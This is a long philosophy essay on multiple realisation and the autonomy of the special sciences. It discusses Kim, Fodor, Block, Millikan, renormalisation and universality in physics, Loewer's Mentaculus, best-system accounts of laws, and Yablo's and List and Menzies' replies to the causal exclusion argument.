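Kim thought psychology would divide by species, with human psychology reducing to human neurobiology, reptile psychology to reptile neurobiology, and so on. He called this local reduction. "Psychology remains scientific, though perhaps not a science," he wrote. Kim agreed that people and animals feel pain, but on his view there are no laws of pain in general, just as there are tables but no laws of tables. If human brains differed from one another in relevant ways, psychology would divide further, and Kim accepted that a psychology of humans is possible only because their brains happen to be similar enough. He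 also gave a causal version of the argument, on which an instance of pain can cause only what its realiser causes. This belongs with his wider argument that mental causes add nothing to physical ones.

Kim later argued more broadly that the special sciences have no laws. *Fodor, Kim and the autonomy of cognitive sciences* describes Fodor as defending the validity of psychological laws and Kim's reductive physicalism as ruling it out. The jade argument offers one way to reach Kim's broader claim. If laws must be projectible, and kinds with really different realisers are not, then a science can have laws only where its kinds have one sort of realiser, and those laws reduce. On this view, geology is about particular physical structures. Block thinks the view is much less plausible for economics and computer science, though he expects Kim to say that computer science is a branch of mathematics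 and that economics combines mathematics with human psychology.

Evolutionary biology is a harder case for Kim. An organism's fitness is, roughly, its prospects of surviving and reproducing, and very different physical features can make an oak and a beetle fit. Sober points out that biologists nevertheless have well-confirmed models that use fitness, such as models of how altruism evolves. These models are no less general even if, as Kim might reply, the general part of them is mathematics and biologists have to measure fitness afresh in each species.

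### Fodor's reply

Early critics of Kim's conclusion included McClamrock, who denied in *Emergence Unscathed* that having many realisers disqualifies psychological kinds from science. Fodor answered Kim at length in a second paper called *Special sciences* (1997), where he still held that psychological states have many realisers and that this refutes reductionism. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* disputes that multiple realisation is common enough to support that conclusion.

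Fodor took the side of the dilemma on which pain's realisers really differ, but denied that this makes pain unprojectible. He argued that pain is unlike jade because its list of possible realisers is open. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, but silicon creatures could be in pain even if none ever has been. Jade is therefore just one mineral or the other, while pain is a property in its own right that new kinds of thing could turn out to have. Block, who reports this reply, thinks it helps Kim, because an open list seems even less likely than a closed one to support predictions from one member to another.

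Fodor also argued from how scientists should choose between hypotheses. Suppose every realiser of P examined so far has led to Q. A cautious scientist would conclude only that these realisers lead to Q, while a bolder one would conclude that they are all cases of P and that P leads to Q. Fodor thought scientists should, other things being equal, prefer the strongest claim that fits the evidence, which here is the bolder one. Sober objects that the two claims do not compete, and that adding something irrelevant to a hypothesis also makes it stronger. He also notes that a reductionist can accept the bolder claim and then explain it in lower-level terms, which seems to me decisive.

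Fodor had no account of why different realisers should behave alike. He asked why there is anything except physics, and admitted he did not know. Loewer looked for the answer in statistical mechanics.

### Block on teacups, eyes and old toothaches

Block's "Disney Principle" is the idea that the laws of nature limit how something that fits a given description can be made. The name refers to Walt Disney's films, in which teacups think and talk, though in reality anything that thinks needs more structure than a teacup has. Block guesses, for example, that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think. The realisers of a mental state may therefore be less varied than Fodor and Kim both assumed.

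Selection and design can add to the resemblance. Eyes have evolved more than once, and every eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it. Natural selection preserves any mechanism that does this. But few materials are transparent enough, so unrelated eyes are alike in some of their materials as well as in what they do.

Block's main example from psychology is a finding by Roger Shepard. Someone who tries a new fruit and likes it will probably reach for a similar one next. Shepard found that the probability of treating a second item like the first falls off exponentially with the distance between them in a space of perceived similarity. The pattern fitted data on how pigeons see colours and how people hear Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build this pattern into a creature, given some simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings.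 So Block would expect to find it in the next evolved species studied, whatever its brain was made of.

Other facts about minds depend on how brains are built. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised aircraft felt tooth pain as their sinuses expanded. US Air Force dentists traced the pain to earlier dental work done without local anaesthetic. Some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek, because the brain areas for the hand and the cheek are next to each other. There is little reason to expect either effect in a creature with a different nervous system.

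Block concludes that projectibility is a matter of degree, and that a kind can be much more projectible for some properties than for others. A million green samples of jadeite would give us a slight reason to expect nephrite to be green, since there is a limited number of ways to make a stone that people would class as jade. He therefore accepts Kim's conclusion for effects like the pilots' toothache, but rejects it for patterns like Shepard's, which hold across physically different realisers. If reduction requires kinds to be all-or-nothing, Block thinks there is no fact about whether perception reduces.

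This reply to Kim comes closer than the others to explaining why different realisers behave alike, but it leaves much unexplained. Block says that nobody knows how strong the limits on building a mind are. It is also easy to invent evolutionary purposes. For example, the distraction pain causes might seem useful because it makes people attend to an injury, but it would hinder someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle. And where the limit is physical, as with transparent materials, physics explains the resemblance, which helps the reductionist's case.

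### Millikan on shared history

Ruth Millikan agrees with Kim about jade. Jadeite and nephrite share many properties, but for different reasons, so we cannot safely infer anything about one from the other. A kind can support a science only if its members are alike for a common reason, and Millikan describes two sorts of common reason.

Samples of diethyl ether are alike because they have the same inner structure, so a chemist who measures the boiling point of one pure sample has measured it for all of them. Millikan calls such kinds eternal. Cats are alike because they are descended from other cats and have copies of genes from the same pool. They form a historical kind, as does the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, since every car of that model came from the same plans and much the same machines and workers. We can therefore study one Valiant to learn about others, including which parts will rust first.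 Copying is imperfect, so we should expect exceptions such as Manx cats, which have no tails. This explanation doesn't need Fodor's long lists of realisers.

Humans and Martians have no such shared history. David Papineau and Graham Macdonald suggested that natural selection could make up for this by favouring different mechanisms with the same effect. Millikan accepts that selection favours such mechanisms. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters, for example, swim with remarkably similar motions, using different bones and muscles. But two creatures that share one useful ability may share no others, and a science needs many generalisations about the same things. Millikan concludes that human, ape, Martian and robot psychology are necessarily separate sciences.

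So Millikan accepts that kinds whose members share only a function are not projectible. She avoids this conclusion for human psychology by treating humans as a historical kind. This explains why we can generalise from one human to another, but mostly by making their realisers similar, since children inherit the mechanism through their parents' genes. It does not explain why different mechanisms would ever behave alike.

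Learning is the exception, because it explains why different mechanisms have the same outcome. People drive to New York by different roads, or take the train or the bus, and they multiply in their heads by different methods. They arrive at the same results because they start with similar goals and use whatever methods they have learned or thought of. Millikan thinks this supports only rough generalisations, however, such as that hungry people find ways of getting food.

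Gresham's law looks like one of these. The more valuable silver coins or shell beads go out of circulation because people notice that they are worth more and keep them. Millikan suggests that when social scientists generalise across very different cultures, those cultures mainly share human psychology. If so, money has many realisers but much the same mechanism underlies the law each time, and the material can be ignored because traders respond to what the money is worth. The law would fail among creatures who did not care which coins they kept, even if their coins were exactly like ours.

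## A gas in a box: why most molecular detail drops out

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each colliding with others billions of times a second. Yet the pressure stays steady, and we can calculate it from the amount of air, the volume and the temperature. Fodor could not explain why very different arrangements of matter obey the same law. Physicists often can for gases and liquids, because they have good theories of both the molecules and the bulk material.

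Woodward's *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* discusses the book *A Middle Way*, in which the philosopher of physics Robert Batterman asks how systems that differ at a small scale can behave in the same way at a larger one. For the pressure of a gas, the answer is mostly that the molecular differences average out.

### From collisions to pressure

A gas exerts pressure because its molecules hit the walls. Take a molecule of mass m in a cubic box of side L, and let u be its speed in the direction of one wall. Each time it bounces off that wall it transfers momentum 2mu, and it returns after a time 2L/u, so the average force it exerts is mu²/L. Adding up the forces from N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives

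pV = N × m × (average of u²)

If the molecules favour no direction, the average of u² is a third of the average squared speed, and so

pV = (2/3) × N × (mean kinetic energy)

The bridge law that sets mean kinetic energy equal to (3/2)kT turns this into pV = NkT, the ideal gas law written with the number of molecules instead of moles.

The molecules' positions do not appear in the result, and their speeds appear only as an average, so the individual motions make no further difference to the pressure.

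The averaging works because there are so many molecules. If a box held only 100, the number in the left half would typically differ from 50 by about 5, or 10%. For a litre of air, the typical difference is less than one part in 10¹¹, far too small for any gauge to detect. All the molecules could gather in the left half, but even with 100 molecules the chance is about one in 10³⁰, provided that each molecule is equally likely to be in either half. That condition is a separate assumption about probability, which the laws of motion do not imply. Loewer's answer to Fodor depends on an assumption of the same kind.

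### A failure: the heat capacity of nitrogen

The same averaging gives the wrong answer for another property of the gas. The molar heat capacity at constant volume is the heat needed to warm one mole of a gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) by one degree without letting it expand. In classical physics, energy spreads equally over all the independent ways in which a molecule can hold it, and each way holds an average of ½RT per mole. A molecule made of two atoms, such as nitrogen, has seven:

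- three for moving through space, one for each dimension;
- two for tumbling end over end;
- two for vibrating, one for the motion of the atoms and one for the stretching of the bond between them.

The classical prediction is therefore 7R/2, or 29.1 joules per degree. At room temperature the measured value for nitrogen is about 20.8 joules, which is 5R/2, as if the molecules did not vibrate.

Quantum mechanics explains the missing R. A bond can gain vibrational energy only in whole steps, and for nitrogen one step is about eleven times kT at room temperature. Collisions rarely supply that much energy, so fewer than one molecule in 50,000 has gained even one step, and vibration absorbs almost none of the heat. At several thousand degrees, collisions supply the energy easily and the heat capacity approaches 7R/2. Chlorine has heavier atoms and a weaker bond, so its steps are smaller, and its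 heat capacity at room temperature is about 25.6 joules, between 5R/2 and 7R/2.

Nitrogen and chlorine obey nearly the same gas law, but differences in their bonds clearly affect how much heat they absorb. Classical physicists could not derive the right heat capacities, which required quantum mechanics, but engineers could still measure them and use them in thermodynamic calculations.

### The number that fluid theory borrows

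Viscosity is also a number that engineers can measure and use without knowing where it comes from. Suppose that a layer of fluid of thickness d lies between two flat plates, and someone slides the upper plate sideways at speed v. The fluid resists with a force

force per unit area = ηv/d

where η is the viscosity. For a plate of one square metre, a layer one millimetre thick and a speed of ten centimetres per second, the force is about 0.1 newtons if the fluid is water and about 8 newtons if it is olive oil.

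The difference comes from the molecules, since the long chains in oil slide past each other less easily than water molecules do. But in the Navier–Stokes equations for ordinary flow, where the fluid hardly compresses, the molecules matter only through the viscosity η and the density ρ. Engineers combine these with the flow's speed v and the obstacle's size l into a single quantity, the Reynolds number ρvl/η. Two flows past obstacles of the same shape form the same pattern if their Reynolds numbers are equal. Someone could replace the water in a tank with oil, raise the speed to compensate, and see the same eddies. This is close to a direct test of conditional irrelevance, because it changes the molecules while keeping the higher-level variable fixed.

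The equations for ordinary flow need no correction, unlike the classical theory of heat capacity. Woodward suggests measuring a higher-level theory's autonomy by how much information it has to take from the lower level. Describing water flow takes very little. Describing ketchup flow takes more, because ketchup gets runnier as it flows faster, so a single value of the viscosity η can't describe it. The Navier–Stokes equations fail altogether in very thin gases, where molecules travel a long way between collisions.

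### Fluids that behave like magnets

Averaging is not enough to explain a stranger kind of agreement. If we heat a liquid and its vapour together in a sealed container, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at a critical temperature T_c the difference between them disappears. Just below that temperature, the difference in density follows the rule

difference in density ∝ (T_c − T)^β

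where β, called a critical exponent, is about 0.33. Carbon dioxide has a critical temperature of 31°C and water one of 374°C, but both have the same exponent. So do some magnets. In these magnets each atom acts as a tiny magnet, which we can picture as an arrow that points either up or down. The overall magnetisation disappears at a critical temperature, and just below it the magnetisation follows the same rule with the same exponent.

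Physicists call this agreement universality. Ordinary averaging cannot explain it, because near the critical temperature the parts no longer act independently. Patches of aligned arrows form at every size, from a few atoms to a large part of the sample. Theories that replace each atom's neighbours with an average wrongly predict an exponent of 1/2.

Kenneth Wilson found the explanation in the early 1970s, building on an idea of Leo Kadanoff's. The method is called renormalisation, and for a magnet it goes roughly as follows:

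1. List the strengths with which the arrows influence one another, with one number for nearest neighbours, another for more distant pairs, and so on.
2. Divide the magnet into blocks two arrows wide, so that each block contains eight. Replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the eight do, and settle ties at random.
3. Work out what influences among the new arrows would produce the same large-scale pattern. These form a new list of numbers.
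4. Shrink the picture until the new arrows are as close together as the old ones were, and repeat.

At the critical temperature, magnets that started with different lists end up with nearly the same one, because most of the differences between the lists shrink with every round. The slowest to shrink falls to about 56% of its size each round, so only about 0.3% of it remains after ten rounds, when each arrow stands for a block 1,024 atoms wide. Physicists call such differences "irrelevant". But a small departure from the critical temperature roughly triples each round, so it is "relevant".

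The exponent follows from how much each round changes the magnetisation and the distance from the critical temperature. Near that temperature, each round triples the distance and multiplies the magnetisation by about 1.43, since a majority vote amplifies any imbalance between up and down arrows. The same rule relating magnetisation to distance must hold before and after the round, so 3^β = 1.43, which gives β ≈ 0.33. These two factors depend only on the final list, so every magnet that reaches that list has the same exponent. A fluid reaches it too, since we can divide the fluid into small cells and treat full and empty cells as up and down arrows.

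Some facts about the system do not drop out, including its number of dimensions and the directions in which its arrows can point. The exponent is 1/8 in a flat sheet of such arrows and about 0.37 in magnets whose arrows can point in any direction. Renormalisation identifies which details matter and which do not. Woodward acknowledges that his definition of conditional irrelevance gives no method for doing this.

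Robertson adds a distinction from the philosopher of physics Alexander Franklin. For the pressure of a gas, the exact state of the molecules drops out, whereas in renormalisation much of the law that governs the parts drops out. This is because the different lists in renormalisation describe different forces.

### What Batterman takes from renormalisation

Batterman distinguishes the question of why this sample of carbon dioxide has an exponent of 0.33 from the question of why carbon dioxide and a magnet have the same exponent. A long enough calculation about the sample's molecules might answer the first question. Separate calculations for the two materials would give the same number without explaining why they match. Sober's derivation of Gresham's law has the same limitation, because it treats coins and shells separately. Renormalisation explains the match by showing that the differences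 between the materials become negligible.

Batterman treats multiple realisation as the same phenomenon as universality, and so as something science can explain. He has also used universality to argue against the idea that a higher-level theory is only apparently autonomous if physics can predict everything in it, since in cases of universality the physics itself shows that the details are irrelevant.

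It is less clear that this counts against reduction, since the calculation begins with forces between the parts, as a reductionist would. Batterman has pointed out that the mathematics gives a perfectly sharp critical point only for an infinite system, and every real magnet is finite. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield replies that a large finite magnet behaves almost exactly like an infinite one, so we can still explain its behaviour by its parts. He seems right about real magnets, because any rounding of the critical point is usually too slight to notice.

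It is unclear how far this explanation extends beyond physics. Neuroscientists know a great deal about neurotransmitters and wiring, and Woodward observes that a usable theory of thought or emotion will have to ignore most of it. He hopes that structures of intermediate size, such as patterns of connection, will help researchers decide what to ignore, as they do for the materials Batterman studies. But he calls this speculative and warns that methods developed for fluids and solids may not work for the brain.

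### Loewer's answer to Fodor

Nobody has a renormalisation calculation for money, so Fodor's question of why there is anything except physics remains open for economics. Loewer first rejects the answer that higher-level laws are simply extra laws. He recalls a story Fodor liked to tell, in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and tells them that any physics will do, so long as it makes those laws hold.

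Loewer calls this view "immensely implausible" and argues against it by comparing two possible worlds with the same physical facts and laws. In one of them, Gresham's law is also a basic law. Since economic facts supervene on physical ones, the good money disappears on the same days in both worlds. The worlds also agree about what would have happened if a government had not issued the bad money, because the physical laws and facts settle that too. Economists in both worlds would find the same evidence and make the same successful predictions, so the extra law would make no observable difference. Loewer allows one possible exception, that Gresham's law might still have held if physics had been Newtonian, but no experiment could check this.

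The argument assumes that the laws of physics leave no gaps for other laws to fill. Loewer notes that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright disputes this, on the grounds that physicists have tested their laws only on very simple systems in special circumstances. He replies that anyone who showed that the laws fail for larger things would win a Nobel Prize.

If there are no extra laws, then the regularities of economics must come from physics. *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics* (Loewer, 2011) argues that the laws of motion alone cannot produce them. Take an ice cube in an isolated pail of warm water. The laws of motion allow the ice to melt, but for some exact arrangements of the molecules they also make it grow, or make the whole pail disperse into a cloud. These laws also work equally well in both directions of time, so if we could reverse the motion of every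 molecule in the water after the ice had melted, the ice would form again.

In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann dealt with the strange cases by considering how rare they are. He defined the entropy of a large-scale condition as

S = k log W

where W measures how many exact states fit that condition. Far more states fit lukewarm water than fit ice in warm water, and nearly all the states that fit ice in warm water lead to melting. If all of them are equally probable, the ice will almost certainly melt.

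Unfortunately, the same reasoning works backwards. Because the laws of motion are symmetrical in time, nearly all the states that fit the half-melted ice cube also come from states of higher entropy. So we would have to conclude that the ice formed by itself from warm water an hour ago. The philosopher of physics David Albert has a remedy, which Loewer adopts. It combines three assumptions:

- the fundamental laws of motion;
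- the past hypothesis, that the universe began in a condition of very low entropy;
- a uniform probability distribution over all the exact states that fit this beginning.

Albert and Loewer call this package the Mentaculus, after a "probability map of the universe" in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*. The past hypothesis makes it overwhelmingly likely that the ice cube used to be larger. Loewer gives a rough argument for extending this reasoning to small systems. When a pail becomes isolated from its surroundings, its exact state is like one picked at random from the states that fit its condition, and nearly all of those lead to the ice melting.

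Loewer then conjectures that every higher-level law has the same source. Given a society with markets, money and a legal system, and a government that introduces bad money, the Mentaculus should make it highly probable that people hoard the good money. If so, there is something except physics, in Loewer's words, "because there is physics". This does explain the case of ice, though the explanation depends on the probability distribution. It remains a conjecture for money because nobody can calculate the probability.

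### Spatulas, gold spheres and baby boys

Weslake, in *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism*, doubts that the Mentaculus's success with heat is a good reason to trust it about everything else. Albert uses the example of a spatula. Without the past hypothesis, a uniform distribution would make the spatula as likely to be in the bathroom as in an equal volume of the kitchen. Albert thinks the past hypothesis corrects this by letting us infer that spatulas are where people put them, and people intend them to be in kitchen drawers. Weslake answers that a low-entropy beginning is equally consistent with powerful aliens who secretly move spatulas to bathrooms. The past hypothesis may be necessary for our ordinary inferences, but Albert has not shown that it is sufficient.

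Weslake also describes a more cautious theory, which Albert himself suggested. It replaces the single probability distribution with the set of all distributions that agree about thermodynamics. This theory makes the same predictions as the Mentaculus about ice but none about spatulas, and the evidence from heat supports both theories equally. So physicists can accept that the Mentaculus is right about heat and remain neutral about the rest.

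Another difficulty is that many higher-level laws depend on historical accidents. If the universe started again from the same low-entropy condition, life would probably develop differently or not at all, and the laws of biology would be different or absent too. Loewer therefore counts a regularity as a law at a given time if the large-scale condition of the universe at that time makes it highly probable. Weslake objects that this counts too many regularities as laws. For example, it has always been very likely that no sphere of gold would be a mile wide, but that is not a law.

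Even if physics made every higher-level law probable, it might not replace the explanations that use those laws. John Arbuthnot found in the early eighteenth century that more boys than girls were born in London in each of 82 years. A physicist with unlimited powers could trace every conception and add up the results. A biologist would explain that natural selection favours equal numbers of men and women at the age of reproduction, so if more boys die young, more boys must be born. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks the physicist's account would leave the pattern looking like a huge coincidence. Albert and Loewer reply that a pattern is no coincidence if the true physics makes it probable. Weslake finds Kitcher's charge hard to make sense of, but thinks the biologist's explanation still has an advantage, because it would apply to populations with a quite different physical make-up.

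### A best system for each science

The dispute also depends on what a law is. Albert and Loewer hold that the laws belong to the "best system", the set of axioms that best combines simplicity with information about the world. Frisch (2010), in *From Arbuthnot to Boltzmann*, sees a conflict between this view and their claim that all laws come from physics. Albert and Loewer judge how informative a system is partly by how useful it is to us, and Frisch argues that by this standard the laws of the special sciences belong in the best system too. This objection seems fair, because axioms don't help an economist study prices if nobody can work out anything about prices from them. Dorst (2023), in *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?*, argues that recent versions of the best-system account also make the past hypothesis unnecessary.

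Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, give up the idea of a single best system. Their main example is Malthus's law of population growth:

P(t) = P₀e^(rt)

Here P₀ is the initial number of, say, rabbits, r is the growth rate and t is the time. With r at 0.7 per year, the population roughly doubles every year. Ecologists treat exponential growth as the default and look for further causes, such as a shortage of food, when a population departs from it. Callender and Cohen compare the law to Newton's first law, which describes how a body moves when no force acts on it.

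Callender and Cohen accept that rabbits supervene on particles. Malthus's law then holds partly because of the laws of physics and partly because of how the particles happened to start out, which can make it look as if the particles were conspiring to obey it. Albert and Loewer avoid this appearance of conspiracy by treating the starting arrangement as probable. Callender and Cohen think this relies on unrealistic assumptions about how the sciences fit together. One of their reasons, Weslake reports, is that a kind in a special science may have an open-ended range of realisers, and it is then unclear how to assign a probability to all of them together.

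Callender and Cohen prefer an account on which each science has its own best system. As *Better Best Systems* (2014) formulates this account, a true generalisation is a law of a science if it is an axiom or theorem of the best system in that science's own vocabulary. Malthus's law can therefore be a law of ecology even if physics does not make it probable. Weslake defends a similar position, and adds that if physics and ecology gave different probabilities for an event, we should use the one from ecology. The regularities that ecologists have observed, like the melting of ice, are also evidence about how the universe began.

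This account explains why ecologists may call Malthus's law a law without justification from physics. It does less to answer Fodor, who wanted to know how so many particles come to behave so regularly. Callender and Cohen reply that in a complex world we should expect some regularities that the laws of physics do not guarantee. That may be true, but renormalisation explains far more than this about magnets.

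### Robertson's partial autonomy

Robertson thinks philosophers have wrongly assumed that a higher-level fact must be either fully independent of physics or only apparently autonomous. In Robertson's view, higher-level facts depend partly on physics, just as a self-governing region can depend on the national government for money and trade agreements and still run its own schools.

Robertson's most detailed example is the kind of physics that Loewer relies on. Let ρ be a probability distribution over all the exact states of a gas, and let ρ_cg be a coarse-grained version that leaves out, for instance, certain correlations between the particles. In general, the way ρ_cg changes depends on the information that the coarse-graining leaves out:

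dρ_cg/dt = f(ρ_cg, ρ, t)

Under two assumptions, however, the equation reduces to

dρ_cg/dt = f(ρ_cg)

and the coarse-grained description is enough to predict its own future. One assumption is that the effects of the missing information fade quickly. The other is that the gas does not begin with finely balanced correlations between its particles. Water in which every molecule has exactly reversed its motion since the ice melted breaks the second assumption. It looks like any other lukewarm water, but ice will form in it.

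Such equations are hard to find, because most ways of simplifying a description leave out something that matters. Even equations that work hold only for a limited time, because an isolated gas will eventually return close to its starting state. For any ordinary amount of gas, this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Robertson thinks we can call a fact autonomous without knowing which details are irrelevant. The wildebeest migration can therefore count as autonomous of quantum mechanics, given the rainfall and the animals' biology, although nobody can derive it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for a gas, because physicists can calculate when a gas's molecular details stop mattering. For the wildebeest, we have to infer that the quantum details don't matter from how well ecologists do without them.

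Partial autonomy also explains why higher-level theories help physicists find lower-level ones, which would be puzzling if the levels were fully independent. According to thermodynamics, black holes have an entropy. A version of string theory yields the same value, and physicists count this in the theory's favour. If thermodynamics were compatible with every possible theory of the small parts, this agreement would not be evidence for any of them.

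## A pigeon that pecks at red: which level does the causing

A generalisation can reliably predict an outcome without describing what causes it. In Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*, a twelve-year-old boy called Douglas gives orders from the top of his grandparents' house early one morning. Alarm clocks ring when he tells his family to wake up, and the sun rises when he points east. If Douglas did this every day, his orders would reliably predict when the courthouse clock was about to strike. But cogwheels make the clock strike, and it would strike even if he stayed in bed.

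In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo uses the story to introduce a worry about minds. Douglas's decision to point comes just before his finger moves, but his nerves and muscles seem to guarantee that movement, as the cogwheels guarantee the strike. So perhaps his decisions have no more effect on his finger than his orders have on the clock.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim turned this worry into an argument against philosophers such as Fodor, who hold that mental properties supervene on physical ones but are not identical to them. In a simplified form it has three premises:

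1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning a physical cause that is enough to bring it about.
2. Physical events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
3. Mental properties are not identical to physical properties.

Suppose the pain of a sprained ankle makes someone wince. A wince is a physical event, so something in the person's nervous system was enough to cause it. If the pain is not identical to anything in the nervous system, then this wince, like every other, had two causes. Kim concluded that we must either identify pain with a physical state or admit that it causes nothing physical. He preferred the first option, making the identification one species at a time, as he had proposed when he compared pain to jade.

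The evidence for the first premise is that physiologists can trace a movement back through the muscle to the chemicals that motor neurons release, and beyond, without needing a non-physical cause. Philosophers often call this premise causal closure. It concerns causes, unlike the closure that researchers test in the Game of Life, which concerns prediction. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, denies that the particle level is causally complete by itself in computers or living things. In a computer, for example, the algorithm determines the outcome. But the algorithm is present in the machine as a pattern of voltages, which is also physical. A sufficient physical cause can therefore still exist, provided that "physical" covers such patterns as well as single particles.

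*Experiments on Causal Exclusion* reports that Kim thought the ban on double causes was "virtually an analytic truth with not much content". The ban is persuasive when the causes are independent. Two members of a firing squad may each fire a fatal shot, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every death had two such causes. However, a pain and the physical state that realises it are not independent, so some philosophers described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) think it harmless for both to cause a wince.

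The argument also applies to any other property with many realisers. If it works, the value of a silver coin never causes anyone to hoard it, because the physical state of the coin and its owner is already enough to cause the hoarding. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is mistaken, since geologists and economists plainly do describe causes. Others reply that we still need to explain how higher-level properties can cause anything when their realisers seem to be enough to produce the effects.

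### Yablo's pigeon

Yablo published his explanation in 1992, using a pigeon called Sophie who has learned to peck at red things and at nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle and she pecks. By Kim's reasoning, the cause was that the triangle was scarlet. This was enough to make her peck, and being scarlet is not the same property as being red, so the redness had nothing left to do. Yablo thinks that the redness was the cause, and we can see why by asking two questions:

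- Would Sophie still have pecked if the triangle had been another shade of red? She would, so "scarlet" is too specific.
- Would she have held back if the triangle had not been red? She would, so "red" is not too broad. "Coloured" is too broad, because she ignores green triangles.

Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect when it is enough for the effect and contains nothing unnecessary. He defines this precisely in terms of screening off, where x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. No part of a proportional cause screens it off from the effect, and the cause screens off everything it is part of.

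"Part" has an unusual sense here. Being red is part of being scarlet in the way that drinking is part of guzzling, because guzzling is drinking and something more. If the triangle had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so the redness screens off the scarlet, which therefore fails the first condition. The redness passes, because she would not have pecked if the triangle had been coloured but not red.

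Yablo treats pain in the same way. If someone would still have winced had a slightly different brain state realised the pain, then the pain screens off the brain state and is the better candidate for the cause of the wince. Kim's argument had seemed to rule out pain having any such advantage over its realiser.

One objection is that pain may not be related to brain states as red is to scarlet. Different shades of one colour exclude each other, so nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over at once. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that mental and physical properties do not meet this requirement or two others like it. Perhaps one person could be in two pain-realising brain states at once. This is a problem for Yablo's talk of parts, but the two questions about Sophie do not depend on it.

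### Changing the colour

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies turn the two questions into a general test. A property F makes a difference to an outcome G if, in all relevantly similar situations, G occurs when F is present and not when F is absent. This is close to Woodward's account of causation, in which a cause is something we could change from outside to change the effect.

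Drug doses are an easy case, because a doctor can set them. Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 milligrams or more and does nothing at smaller doses. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. The cause was a dose of at least 150 milligrams. It was not a dose of exactly 150, because 200 would also have worked, or a dose of more than 50, because 100 would have failed.

The test does not always favour the higher level. Imagine a second pigeon that has learned to peck only at scarlet, and ignores crimson and every other red. The results for the two pigeons are:

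| Pigeon pecks at | Proposed cause | Does it always peck when this is present? | Does it never peck when this is absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any red | Red | Yes | Yes |
| Any red | Scarlet | Yes | No, it pecks at crimson |
| Scarlet only | Red | No, it ignores crimson | Yes |
| Scarlet only | Scarlet | Yes | Yes |

For the second pigeon, the lower-level property is the cause, and List and Menzies say that it excludes the higher-level one. For Sophie, the higher-level property excludes the lower-level one. So Kim was wrong to think that we could settle the matter by analysing the concept of causation, because the answer differs between the two pigeons. List and Menzies call a causal relation realisation-insensitive if it still holds after small changes in how the cause is realised. When a higher-level causal relation is realisation-insensitive, the higher-level cause excludes its realiser.

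Yablo gives the higher level a larger causal role. He finds it absurd to say that redness makes no difference even to a pigeon trained on a single shade, since the redness is part of the shade and a part does not compete with its whole. But a practical person would want to know that painting the triangle a different red will stop that pigeon from pecking, and someone told only that redness causes the pecking would wrongly expect it to continue.

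List and Menzies also apply the test to an experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a brain region that encodes intentions to reach for a target. A computer program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average firing rate. If another sequence with the same rate would have led to the same movement, the intention caused the movement rather than the exact sequence.

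This is good evidence for choosing a coarse description over a fine one, but not for choosing a mental description over a neural one. An average firing rate is a property of neurons. If it closely matches the intention, it will pass the test whenever the intention does, and Kim could say that the intention and the firing rate are the same thing.

The result of the test also depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. Suppose the only red card in Sophie's laboratory is scarlet and all the others are green. If the triangle had not been scarlet, it would have been green, and she would not have pecked. Both "scarlet" and "red" then pass the test. List and Menzies accept that someone has to choose the comparison, and suggest that the higher-level sciences usually require a causal relation to hold across different realisers. This rule is reasonable, but it assumes part of the answer.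 *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) proposes a different test, closer to Yablo's, which still allows the special sciences to have causes of their own.

Shepard's finding about similarity suggests that a real pigeon, unlike Sophie, would peck gradually less as the colour moved away from the shades used in its training. The exact shade would then make some difference even among reds, so neither "red" nor "scarlet" would pass the test perfectly.

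### A rule about causes or about speaking

Philosophers who accept that "red" is the better answer may still deny that "scarlet" is false. Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021) discusses an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a variable Y depends on a variable X, and Y is 6 when X is 3 or 22. If X is 3, it seems true that this caused Y to be 6, although 22 would have had the same result. Thomas Bontly argues that proportionality is at best a rule about the use of language. Saying that the scarlet colour caused the pecking suggests that other reds would not have, just as saying that some of the guests have left suggests that others are still there. Either statement could be true even if what it suggests is false.

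Woodward mostly agrees, and distinguishes two faults in causal claims. A claim may describe a dependence that does not exist, as when someone says that Sophie pecks at any coloured target, or it may leave out one that does. "The scarlet colour caused her to peck" has only the second fault, because it omits that she would also peck at other reds. On this view, proportionality is a matter of degree, and a claim can be true without being very proportional.

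If this is right, redness and scarlet are both causes of Sophie's pecking, so List and Menzies can't conclude that the redness excludes the scarlet as a cause. But a reply to Kim needs only the claim that redness is a cause, which Woodward keeps.

Both sides have relied heavily on what seems natural to say, and there is little evidence about whether other people agree. In 2021 Woodward knew of no experiment that had asked people about red and scarlet. He knew of one relevant study, in which Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng found in 2000 that considerations like proportionality strongly influenced causal judgements.

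### Dependence and production

Kim's more fundamental reply was that causation is the production of an effect, which is a stronger relation than dependence. On this view, Sophie's pecking depends on the redness, but a physical process that began with light of a particular wavelength produced it. The two questions about other colours are about dependence, so answering them cannot show that redness produces anything.

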